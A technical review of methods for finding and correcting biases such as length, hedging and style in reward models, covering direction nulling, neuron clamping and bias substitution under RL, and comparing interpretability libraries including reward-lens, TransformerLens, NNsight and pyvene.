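Fein and colleagues class a bias as low-complexity if removing a direction usefully corrects it, and as high-complexity if not. They count length, hedging and position as low-complexity, and sycophancy and model style as high-complexity. They argue that a linear correction cannot work for style, but they report no attempt at one.

Independent evidence comes from iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, removes the direction it used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the second classifier does no better than chance, one direction held all the linearly readable information. The table gives the range of AUC across the five models, where 0.5 is chance.

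| Property | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

The results for length and hedging fit the classification well, except for length in the small Qwen-based model, where the second classifier still reached 0.77. Style and position both start at moderate values and fall close to chance after one direction is removed, except for style in the Llama-based Skywork model. On this measure alone, style and position would belong in the same class.

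For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. Its near-chance values suggest that the final state represents both kinds of agreement alike, which is also how Fein and colleagues interpret them. The values give no reason to think that agreement itself takes many directions to represent. If both kinds are represented alike, subtracting a single direction affects them equally. A more elaborate edit at the same layer could not separate them either, because the layer would lack information about which suggestions are correct.

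### Accuracy, score scale and best-of-N

Removing a direction could also damage judgments unrelated to the bias. On RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy was 70.1% before nulling. It was 69.3% after nulling length, position, or all the directions together, and 70.1% after nulling hedging. Fein and colleagues tested statistically whether the loss was smaller than 5 points, a margin they chose because the top five models on the leaderboard are about that far apart. This margin is lenient, and the largest losses, about 2 points in DeBERTa and the Ai2 model, are well within it.

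Scores can change much more than accuracy. In one of the Skywork models, nulling the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy moved by only 0.1. Fein and colleagues interpret narrower gaps as a sign that spurious correlations are gone, but it seems unlikely that hedging accounted for three quarters of the gap across questions about safety, mathematics and facts. More likely, the direction also carried a good deal of information about general quality, which the remaining directions represent well enough to preserve the ranking.

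Reward scale matters in reinforcement learning because the reward is weighed against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by four. A developer who uses the edited head without adjusting the penalty may therefore get a policy that changes less, for reasons unrelated to hedging.

Fein and colleagues came closest to such training with best-of-N sampling. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. They built a new length direction from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from GSM8K, so the experiment does not test whether the earlier direction transfers. Removing this direction lowered the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10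 to 0.04. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited model's picks for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5 to 54.4%. The win rate for the Ai2 model was 46.2%, so the edit made its picks worse.

They repeated the test on 807 GSM8K questions, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

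### Holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues change the activations of individual neurons. They measured five surface features of an answer: its length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, the share of its words that also occur in the prompt, the number of exclamation marks, and the amount of bold text. They correlated each feature with every neuron's activation at the last token on 500 examples from RewardBench. For each feature, they selected the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

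They tested two reward models, FsfairX (built on Llama 3 8B) and a GRM (built on Gemma 2 2B). They searched over values of k using the same 500 examples and chose 1,900 neurons in FsfairX (0.085% of the total) and 21,500 in the GRM (1.7%).

The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis. An answer x affects its score along two routes, one through the selected neurons m and one through everything else. The ordinary score difference between two answers contains both routes and is the total effect:

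r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)).

The controlled direct effect holds the neurons at the same value m* for both answers, so that only the other route can produce a difference:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

Suppose the score is the quality of the content plus half the activation of one length neuron. Answer 1 has a content value of 3 and an activation of 1, and answer 2 has a content value of 2 and an activation of 5. Their scores are 3.5 and 4.5, so the longer answer scores higher. If the activation is held at 2 for both, the scores are 4 and 3, and the better answer scores higher. Holding it at 0 would give the same difference. In a real network the choice of value matters, because later layers respond to it nonlinearly. Shinoda and colleagues found that setting activations to their medians worked better than setting them to zero or giving one answer the other's activations.

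The result isolates content quality only if the selected neurons encode only the surface features. Selecting neurons by correlation cannot guarantee this. In data where good answers tend to be long, a neuron that tracks thoroughness will correlate with length, and holding it constant will also remove thoroughness from the score.

### Small changes and a missing control

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with two corrections that need only the answer's length. One, a length penalty, subtracts one point from the score per 1,000 characters. The other, a regression method, estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate. The more elaborate style belongs to the better answer in RM-Bench's easy pairs and to the worse answer in its hard pairs.

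To measure the effect on training, they used each version of the reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval. The last two columns give the win rates with and without an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted |
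|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 88.96 | 86.68 | 45.68 | 37.53 | 47.47 |
| GRM, length penalty | 89.13 | 84.00 | 51.25 | 44.49 | 40.18 |
| GRM, regression | 88.71 | 69.52 | 66.96 | 39.77 | 47.59 |
| GRM, neurons at medians | 89.13 | 86.18 | 47.59 | 41.89 | 50.13 |
| FsfairX | 86.68 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 37.78 | 49.74 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 89.67 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 44.03 | 46.88 |
| FsfairX, regression | 90.08 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 43.11 | 47.07 |
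| FsfairX, neurons at medians | 86.80 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 39.49 | 51.19 |

On RewardBench, fixing the neurons raised FsfairX's score from 86.68 to 86.80, or about three more correct pairs out of roughly 2,500. The length penalty raised it to 89.67. Shinoda and colleagues' method does avoid the losses that the other corrections cause on easy pairs, as they stress, but so would any edit that changes very little. FsfairX's accuracy fell slightly on hard pairs, where a less biased model should improve.

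The method did better on AlpacaEval. Fixing the neurons raised both the unadjusted and length-adjusted win rates for both reward models, and it gave a higher unadjusted rate than the length penalty each time. The length penalty gave a higher length-adjusted rate, which is more relevant for a correction of length bias. Each method led on the same rate when Gemma 2 9B replaced Llama 3 8B. Truthfulness scores rose by at most one point, in three of the four combinations of reward model and language model.

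Reduced bias probably did not produce these gains for FsfairX. The preferred answer was longer in 63.2% of the training pairs chosen by the original model and 63.4% of those chosen by the edited one. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more bold text rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. Labels that are no less biased should not yield a less biased language model, so the 1.7-point improvement in the adjusted rate may come from chance or from some other change in the labels. The results for the GRM, which had many more fixed neurons, support the method better. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%.

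Shinoda and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen neurons. Repeating the DPO training with the same number of random neurons, in the same layers, held at their medians would show how much of the gain depends on which neurons are selected. They did leave out one feature at a time with FsfairX and Llama 3 8B, and the adjusted rate varied between 37.1 and 40.0. Leaving out the overlap neurons gave a higher rate than fixing all five kinds. They report one result per setting, so variation between training runs could account for much of that range.

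### Early neurons and a last-layer direction

Most of the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues selected are in the early layers. The neurons for length are mainly in the part of the attention sublayer that computes queries, which determine what the last token reads from the rest of the text. Many of the neurons for the other features are in the MLPs. The main exception was overlap in FsfairX. *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses sparse-autoencoder features linked to style, also finds formatting features mostly in early layers. It reports an average gain of 7.3 points across six reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

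Fein and colleagues, by contrast, removed the length bias at the end of the network. The two findings are compatible because information about length can enter the residual stream early and either stay there or pass through later sublayers until it reaches the reward head. An early neuron can therefore affect the score without writing along w_r. Nulling acts on the final result, so it does not show where the bias began.

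Neither study establishes which layers cause the bias. Early layers represent surface features of text whether or not the model later uses them, so a search for correlations with length or bold text would tend to point to early layers in any language model. Shinoda and colleagues fixed their neurons in all layers at once, without comparing the effects of early and late ones. The two groups also worked on different reward models.

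Applying the methods to the same model would test whether the early neurons supply the length signal along p. If they do, holding them at their medians should bring the final states of verbose and concise answers closer together along p. If the distance stays the same, the length information the head uses must come from elsewhere.

Locating a fault could also guide retraining. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes finding the circuits that handle rare inputs and strengthening them with extra data and regularisation, but the paper contains no experiments.

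### When one bias replaces another

A correction that works on fixed answers can fail once a language model trains against the corrected score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues followed up their work on nulling with a reinforcement learning experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against the Llama-based Skywork V2 model and subtracted a penalty for every token. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each.

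The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The language model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy showed no clear change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift. The language model probably learned to drop hedges because they take up tokens and the reward model already scores them low, so it could shorten answers this way without losing reward.

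Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which answers the language model tends to write, and a fixed set does not contain that information. They reviewed 30 published corrections, including their own nulling method, and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing each correction on at least two language models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

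The experiment used a length penalty, so it does not show what happens when a language model trains against a nulled reward model. Nadaf raises the same question about edited heads. Repeating the runs with w_r′ in place of w_r in the Skywork model would answer it for length, provided the two versions of the score have the same scale.

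## A dedicated reward-model tool or a general intervention framework

Most of the experiments described so far need software that can read or change the vectors inside a reward model while it runs. Researchers can use a library written for reward models, such as reward-lens, or program the analysis in a general intervention framework, which gives access to the internals of many kinds of network but has nothing built in for handling rewards. The choice can affect results as well as convenience, since several of the doubts about Nadaf's findings concern how reward-lens calculates them.

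### Why Nadaf wrote a separate library

Nadaf argues mainly against building on TransformerLens, whose analysis functions require a probability for every token in a vocabulary and return results indexed by token. A reward model returns one number, so functions for choosing a target token are of no use and could mislead. Nadaf judged it cleaner to write new functions than to patch the old ones.

Reward models also store the same parts under different names. The layers may be at model.layers, transformer.h or gpt_neox.layers, and the head may be called score, classifier or v_head. The reward-lens library handles these differences with an adapter, a set of eleven small functions that return, for example, the list of layers, the MLP of a given layer, or w_r and b_r. The lens, the patcher and the other tools call only these functions, so Nadaf only had to write each tool once. The library has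 adapters for Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and ArmoRM, and a generic one that searches a model for familiar names. Nadaf estimates that an adapter for an unusual model takes about 50 lines of code.

Adapters can also handle differences between models that matter more than names. Gemma 2, for example, applies an extra normalisation to each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. If a program records the output before this step, it misses the rescaling and the attributions no longer add up. Once the adapter corrects for this, every tool in the library benefits.

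Nadaf's third argument concerns the format of the results. Component attribution and activation patching both return 64 numbers, labelled with the same list of components, so a user can plot one against the other with a single line of code. The two kinds of result have different type names, to discourage users from reading an attribution as a causal effect. The shared format made it easy to discover that the two measures disagree, but it does not ensure that they are comparable. The attributions refer to the last token of each answer, while the patcher copies activations position by position from the start of the text.

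Nadaf acknowledges that the library had to rebuild the machinery for attaching hooks, which TransformerLens already had. The design also excludes reward models with nonlinear heads, because they have no single w_r. The generic adapter may not enforce that exclusion. If it finds no head with a familiar name, it takes the last linear layer in a sequence of layers, and nonlinear heads are often sequences of two linear layers with an activation function between them. If the middle of the head is as wide as the residual stream, the library could project hidden states onto weights meant for the head's internal activations without raising an error.

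On one GPU with 80 GB of memory, component attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair for Skywork, and a full set of bias probes takes about 5 minutes. Patching all 64 sublayers takes 30 minutes, which is surprisingly long. A lens trace runs the model twice in 5 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds per run including storing activations. At that rate, 64 patched runs would take less than 3 minutes. The 90-pair test of attribution against patching would then take about 4 hours per model instead of 45, which would remove the main practical reason for relying on single pairs.

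### Reading and changing any network

Nadaf lists the paper on NNsight, a general framework, among the references but does not discuss it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the framework as an extension of PyTorch, the software in which most open models run. Inside a block of code called a trace, the user can treat the input, output and gradient of every module as ordinary variables. Using a variable reads the activation, and assigning a new value to it changes the run. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

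NNsight first records these lines as a graph of operations, with connections that take values out of the network and put values back. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit cannot depend on a value that the network computes later. When the trace ends, NNsight runs the network and the recorded operations together and returns only the values the user marked with .save().

Since the graph is separate from the network, users can also send the graph to another computer. Adding remote=True to the trace sends it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded and spreads the biggest, such as Llama 3.1 405B, over several machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service partly because interpretability research lags behind the best open models. In their survey of 184 papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, where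 guessing yields 25%.

A reward lens would suit this arrangement well. If the program projects the hidden states onto w_r inside the trace, the server has to return only 32 numbers per answer for a model like Skywork, instead of 32 vectors with 131,072 entries in total. But NDIF hosts only a selection of models, and a hosted copy of Llama cannot replace a reward model built on Llama, because reward training usually changes the body of the network as well as the head. Researchers can set up their own server with the published code, but no such software works on a reward model whose developer keeps the weights private.

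In *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), users describe an intervention by naming a layer, a component and a type of change, instead of programming it. The types include replacing an activation, adding a vector to it, setting it to zero and only recording it. Users can chain interventions, so that a later one acts on a network altered by an earlier one, and they can define new types in a few lines of code. The library saves the description in a file that other researchers can download and apply to the same model. Shinoda and colleagues' repair, which holds selected neurons at their medians, would fit this format well.

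Interventions in pyvene can also contain trainable parameters. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on Pythia-6.9B with sentences such as "John walked because he". At each layer and position, they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun from the hidden state, and also searched for a single direction whose replacement would change the pronoun. The probe reached 100% accuracy at almost all of them, while the replacement worked at far fewer. Nadaf built reward-lens to expose this same difference between reading information from a model and changing its output, but Wu and colleagues found it with a general tool.

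Neither NNsight nor pyvene requires a vocabulary output, so Nadaf's argument against TransformerLens does not apply to them. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user multiplies the final hidden state by the vocabulary matrix in a separate line of code. Replacing that matrix with w_r would give a score.

Speed is little reason to prefer one general tool over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used four libraries to load Llama-3.1-8B and patch activations on a batch of 32 short sentences. One of them, baukit, is a small set of utilities for recording and editing activations.

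| Library | Loading the model (seconds) | Patching (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.33 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.34 |

They conclude that the choice should depend on features, ease of use and compatibility. Nadaf's patcher in reward-lens needs about 28 seconds per sublayer, more than 80 times as long. Nadaf used an older GPU and different texts, but the amount of text is similar, since 32 short sentences contain about as many words as one long answer. Most of the gap probably comes from how reward-lens carries out each patch.

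### TransformerLens before and after version 3

In 2023, EleutherAI, a research group, published an early walkthrough that applied TransformerLens to preference-based training. It uses TRLX, an open-source library for RLHF, to train a small GPT-2 model to write negative film reviews. On the prompt "This movie was really", the logit for "bad" minus the logit for "good" was −0.09 in the original model and 2.02 in the trained model. Copying the outputs of two attention heads in layer 10 from the trained model into the original made the original give "bad" a higher logit than "good".

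TransformerLens made the language model easy to study, but the analysis leaves out the reward model, which supplied the training signal. TRLX wraps the language model in an object with additional heads, which the walkthrough discards before loading the model into TransformerLens. The walkthrough lists one of these, the value head, which estimates future reward during PPO, as something to examine later. Its text describes the reward model as a version of GPT-2, while its code loads a classifier named distilbert-imdb.

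At that time, developers had to convert each model that TransformerLens supported into the library's own transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a grant request, describes the extensive reimplementation and checking that every new architecture required. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, on 17 April 2026. TransformerBridge keeps the original model from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and attaches hooks through an adapter. The first release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The reward-lens library, which appeared in the same month, has essentially the same design, so Nadaf's criticism of TransformerLens applies partly to a version that was about to become obsolete.

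However, TransformerLens still assumes a vocabulary output. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.utilities.architectures module* lists five types of model, but not the sequence classifier, which Hugging Face's software uses to load most scalar reward models. The standard layouts in its *Architecture Adapter Specification* end in a vocabulary matrix, and the specification's list of components has no entry for a reward head. In the source code, the bridge takes the vocabulary size from the tokenizer and uses it as the output size unless the adapter specifies otherwise.

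A developer could probably add scalar reward models without changing TransformerLens itself. The bridge accepts a model the user has already loaded, or a different model class. The example in its source code is a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows another, a task that also has no vocabulary output. The specification includes a general component for any linear layer, which could hold the reward head. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, outside packages can register their own adapters, but there is no tested adapter for a reward model.

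Such an adapter would have to avoid conveniences designed for language models. Some tokenizers, including OLMo's, add an end marker to every text, and the bridge removes it so that the model can continue the text. If a reward model learned to give its score at that marker, removing the marker would make the head read the preceding token instead, and the program would still return a plausible number.

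Another trap is the optional compatibility mode, which restores the weight processing of earlier versions, according to TransformerLens's migration guide. One step centres the vocabulary matrix by subtracting the average row from every row. This shifts every logit by the same amount, so a language model's probabilities stay the same. But a reward head with only one row equals its own average, so centring would turn w_r into a vector of zeros, which a user would notice at once. With ArmoRM's 19 rows, the error would be harder to spot because the scores would still vary. Each objective would lose the average of the 19 directions, which Nadaf uses to represent the whole model.

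### The reward lens as a short program

The lens takes little code. The pseudocode below, in the style of NNsight, is for a Llama-based model with a single scalar head. The function `size` returns the root mean square of a vector's entries.

```
def reward_lens(rm, prompt, preferred, dispreferred):
    w, b = reward_head(rm)                        # A: is the head one fixed row?
    gain = rm.model.norm.weight
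    curves = []
    for answer in (preferred, dispreferred):
        tokens, mask = chat_format(prompt, answer)   # B: same format as in training?
        last = last_real_token(mask)                 # C: padding on which side?
        with rm.trace(tokens, mask):
            states = [layer.output[last].save() for layer in rm.model.layers]
            score = rm.output.save()
        curve = [dot(w, gain * h / size(h)) + b for h in states]   # D: which normalisation?
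        assert close(curve[-1], score)
        curves.append(curve)
    return curves[0] - curves[1]                  # E: which tokens correspond?
```

The `assert` line stops the program if the last point of any curve differs from the model's own score. This catches some of the errors that could enter at the marked lines.

| Line | Possible error | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: head | The model weights its outputs differently for each prompt, and the program uses a fixed average | Yes |
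| B: format | The text lacks an end marker or other formatting that the model saw in training | No, because the model scores the same faulty text |
| C: last token | The program reads a padding token or a token in the middle of the answer | Yes, if the model itself finds the right token |
| D: normalisation | The scaling of earlier layers shifts the crystallisation depth | Only at the last layer |
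| E: alignment | The program compares or exchanges activations from tokens with different roles | No |

The error with the last token arises when a program processes several texts together and pads the shorter ones to the same length as the longest. The reward-lens library finds the position of the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. If a text of 7 tokens shares a batch with one of 10 and the padding is on the right, the real tokens of the shorter text occupy positions 0 to 6, and the formula correctly returns 6. If the padding is on the left, they occupy positions 3 to 9, but the formula still returns 6, which is the position of the fourth token. Nadaf's wrapper pads on the right, so the formula works there, but it can return the wrong position if a user copies it into a program whose tokenizer pads on the left.

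The check also needs a tolerance that suits the model's score scale. A tolerance of 0.01 is strict for Skywork, whose scores for two answers typically differ by several points. ArmoRM's scores for correct and incorrect answers differ by only 0.02 on average, so with the same tolerance an error half that size could pass.

Nadaf checks that the attributions add up to the score. This check cannot work for ArmoRM with the averaged direction, even if the program handles the normalisation correctly, so the tests must either leave out ArmoRM or compare the attributions with something other than its real score.

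Token alignment causes little trouble in the lens, which always compares the last token of one answer with the last token of the other. It becomes a serious problem once a user extends the program to patching. In pyvene, the user has to state the positions for each patch, such as copying position 6 of one text to position 3 of another, which makes the choice visible but not necessarily correct. A comment in one of Wu and colleagues' own examples calls position 3 the third token, but counting starts at 0. In "The capital of Spain is", the code therefore changes the activation at "Spain" instead of "of". The documentation in TransformerLens' source code warns of a similar problem. By default, the bridge puts a start marker in front of a text, so positions counted without it are off by one.

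### Errors that a shared library prevents or spreads

A library saves each user from having to solve the same small problems again, such as finding the reward head, choosing the last token and removing hooks after use. In plain PyTorch, a hook stays attached to the network until the program removes it, so if the program stops early, later runs in the same session may use the altered network and return wrong scores without warning. The reward-lens library removes its hooks even after an error, and NNsight limits its edits to the trace.

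The same mechanism passes on the developer's questionable decisions. Everyone who uses reward-lens with its default settings gets unnormalised lens curves, an averaged direction for ArmoRM, patches copied by position and bias probes with one to three pairs. If ten groups used the library to study ten reward models and all found large patch effects in the early layers, copying by position could have produced the pattern every time, even though the agreement would look like a strong replication. If each group wrote its own program, they would probably make different mistakes, and the disagreements would prompt someone to look for the cause. A second implementation is therefore a better check than a second study with the same one.

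Errors in a shared library are also easier to repair, because a single correction reaches every future user, whereas mistakes in private scripts may never be found. The correction does not change results that are already published, so researchers need to report which version of the library they used and which settings they changed.

Small samples are also a problem with general libraries. EleutherAI's walkthrough used one and rests on a single prompt. NNsight and pyvene leave the number of examples and the statistical test to the user, and nothing in them discourages a conclusion from a single pair. A reward-model library is a better place to enforce good practice because its developer knows how the results will be used. It could report confidence intervals by default and withhold effect sizes for samples smaller than the 30 pairs Nadaf recommends.

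Automatic tests also have limits. Every TransformerLens adapter is tested by comparing its output with that of the original Hugging Face model. This can confirm that the wrapper has not changed the model, but not that an analysis built on it is right. NNsight can check the shapes and data types of the values in a trace before running it, which would catch a vector of the wrong length but not one of the right length taken from the wrong token. Cases where the correct result is known make better tests for a reward-model library. For instance, comparing the last MLP's direct and total effects on two answers of different lengths would probably have exposed the problem with copying by position.

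### Which tool for which reward model

The tools differ most in the kinds of reward model they can handle.

| | reward-lens | TransformerLens 3 | NNsight | pyvene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scalar head | Built in | Needs a new adapter | User adds a few lines | User adds a few lines |
| ArmoRM's gated head | Average direction, with the 19 separate ones available | Needs a new adapter | User can read the gate and combine the directions | User can read the gate and combine the directions |
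| Generative judge | Not covered | Main use | Covered | Covered, including edits while the judge writes |
| Models too large for one GPU | Not described | Can split a model over several GPUs | Several machines, or remotely on NDIF | Named as future work |

For generative judges, the general tools have a clear advantage, because much of the existing software for language models applies to them directly. Suppose a judge ends its verdict with the token "A" or "B". The difference between the two logits is

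logit_A − logit_B = (u_A − u_B) · h,

where u_A and u_B are the rows of the vocabulary matrix for the two tokens and h is the normalised hidden state just before the verdict. The vector u_A − u_B then plays the part of w_r. EleutherAI's walkthrough used the same construction for "bad" and "good". It covers only the moment of the verdict, though. If the judge has already written that answer A is better, the hidden state may simply carry that sentence forward, and a researcher would have to patch activations earlier in the written reasoning.

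A general framework can also handle the implicit reward of a DPO model, since the user can trace the model and its reference model on the same text and subtract their log probabilities. Reward-lens also has limited support for reward models that score each step of a solution separately. Nadaf says that it can score single steps but cannot yet find where a step begins or trace a step's score to components.

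The choice also depends on model size. Nadaf wants to extend the experiments to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 680 GB, more than the combined memory of eight GPUs of the kind Nadaf used. A private NDIF server would suit that study better than the current reward-lens library. TransformerLens might work for models of intermediate size. Larson announced that version 3 had dropped the option to spread a model over several devices, but the bridge's source code now includes it again.

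The methods covered earlier also need different tooling. Christian and colleagues' ranking of tokens needs only ordinary code for running the model, and any of these tools can null a direction. To repeat Shinoda and colleagues' experiment in reward-lens, a user would have to write extra hooks, because the library records only the outputs of whole sublayers and layers. NNsight already exposes the inner modules.

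Every option depends on other people to maintain it. The reward-lens library is at version 1.0.0 and has a single author, who tested it with one version of Hugging Face's software. A change in how that software names or returns a layer's output could break the adapters. TransformerLens has many contributors, but Larson became its primary maintainer only in February 2026, after the previous one had to step back. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer, so any reward-model analysis built on it will have to be moved to the bridge. The NNsight project has support from the US National Science Foundation and a larger team, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

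### Between the two

A small reward module could run on a general framework and contain only what is specific to rewards: finding the head, formatting the text, locating the last token, normalising the states, matching tokens between answers and checking the result against the model's score. The framework would supply the hooks, gradients and remote execution. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that pyvene can run on top of NNsight, so this layering is practical. The adapter in reward-lens already separates the reward-specific analyses from the details of each model family, which should make the underlying hooks easier to replace.

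This looks like the best arrangement for new work. The reward-specific part is short enough for another researcher to read in full, which is important because most of the errors discussed here do not show in the output. A user who needs a quick survey of a Llama-based scalar model can still start with reward-lens, as long as the conclusions do not depend on its patching results for answers of different lengths.

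RewardBench's software offers a simpler aid, a display of the score token by token. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, applying the head at any token gives the score the model would assign if the text ended there. For "2+2 equals 5.", the display could show whether the score falls at the "5" or only at the full stop. Unlike the lens, which tracks the score across layers, this display tracks it across the text. Scores before the end need careful interpretation because the head is trained on complete answers, so a drop in the middle of a sentence may only mean that the sentence is unfinished.

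Published evidence does not show whether dedicated or general software leads to fewer errors. Nadaf argues for the design of reward-lens but does not repeat an analysis in another framework, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' benchmark compares only the speed of four general tools. A direct comparison would take fairly little work. One researcher could analyse 30 preference pairs in Skywork with reward-lens while another, without seeing its code, wrote the same analyses in NNsight. Half the pairs should have answers of equal length. If the results agreed for those pairs but differed for the rest, that would suggest a problem with token alignment. The effects of the last layer's MLP would then show which program was wrong.
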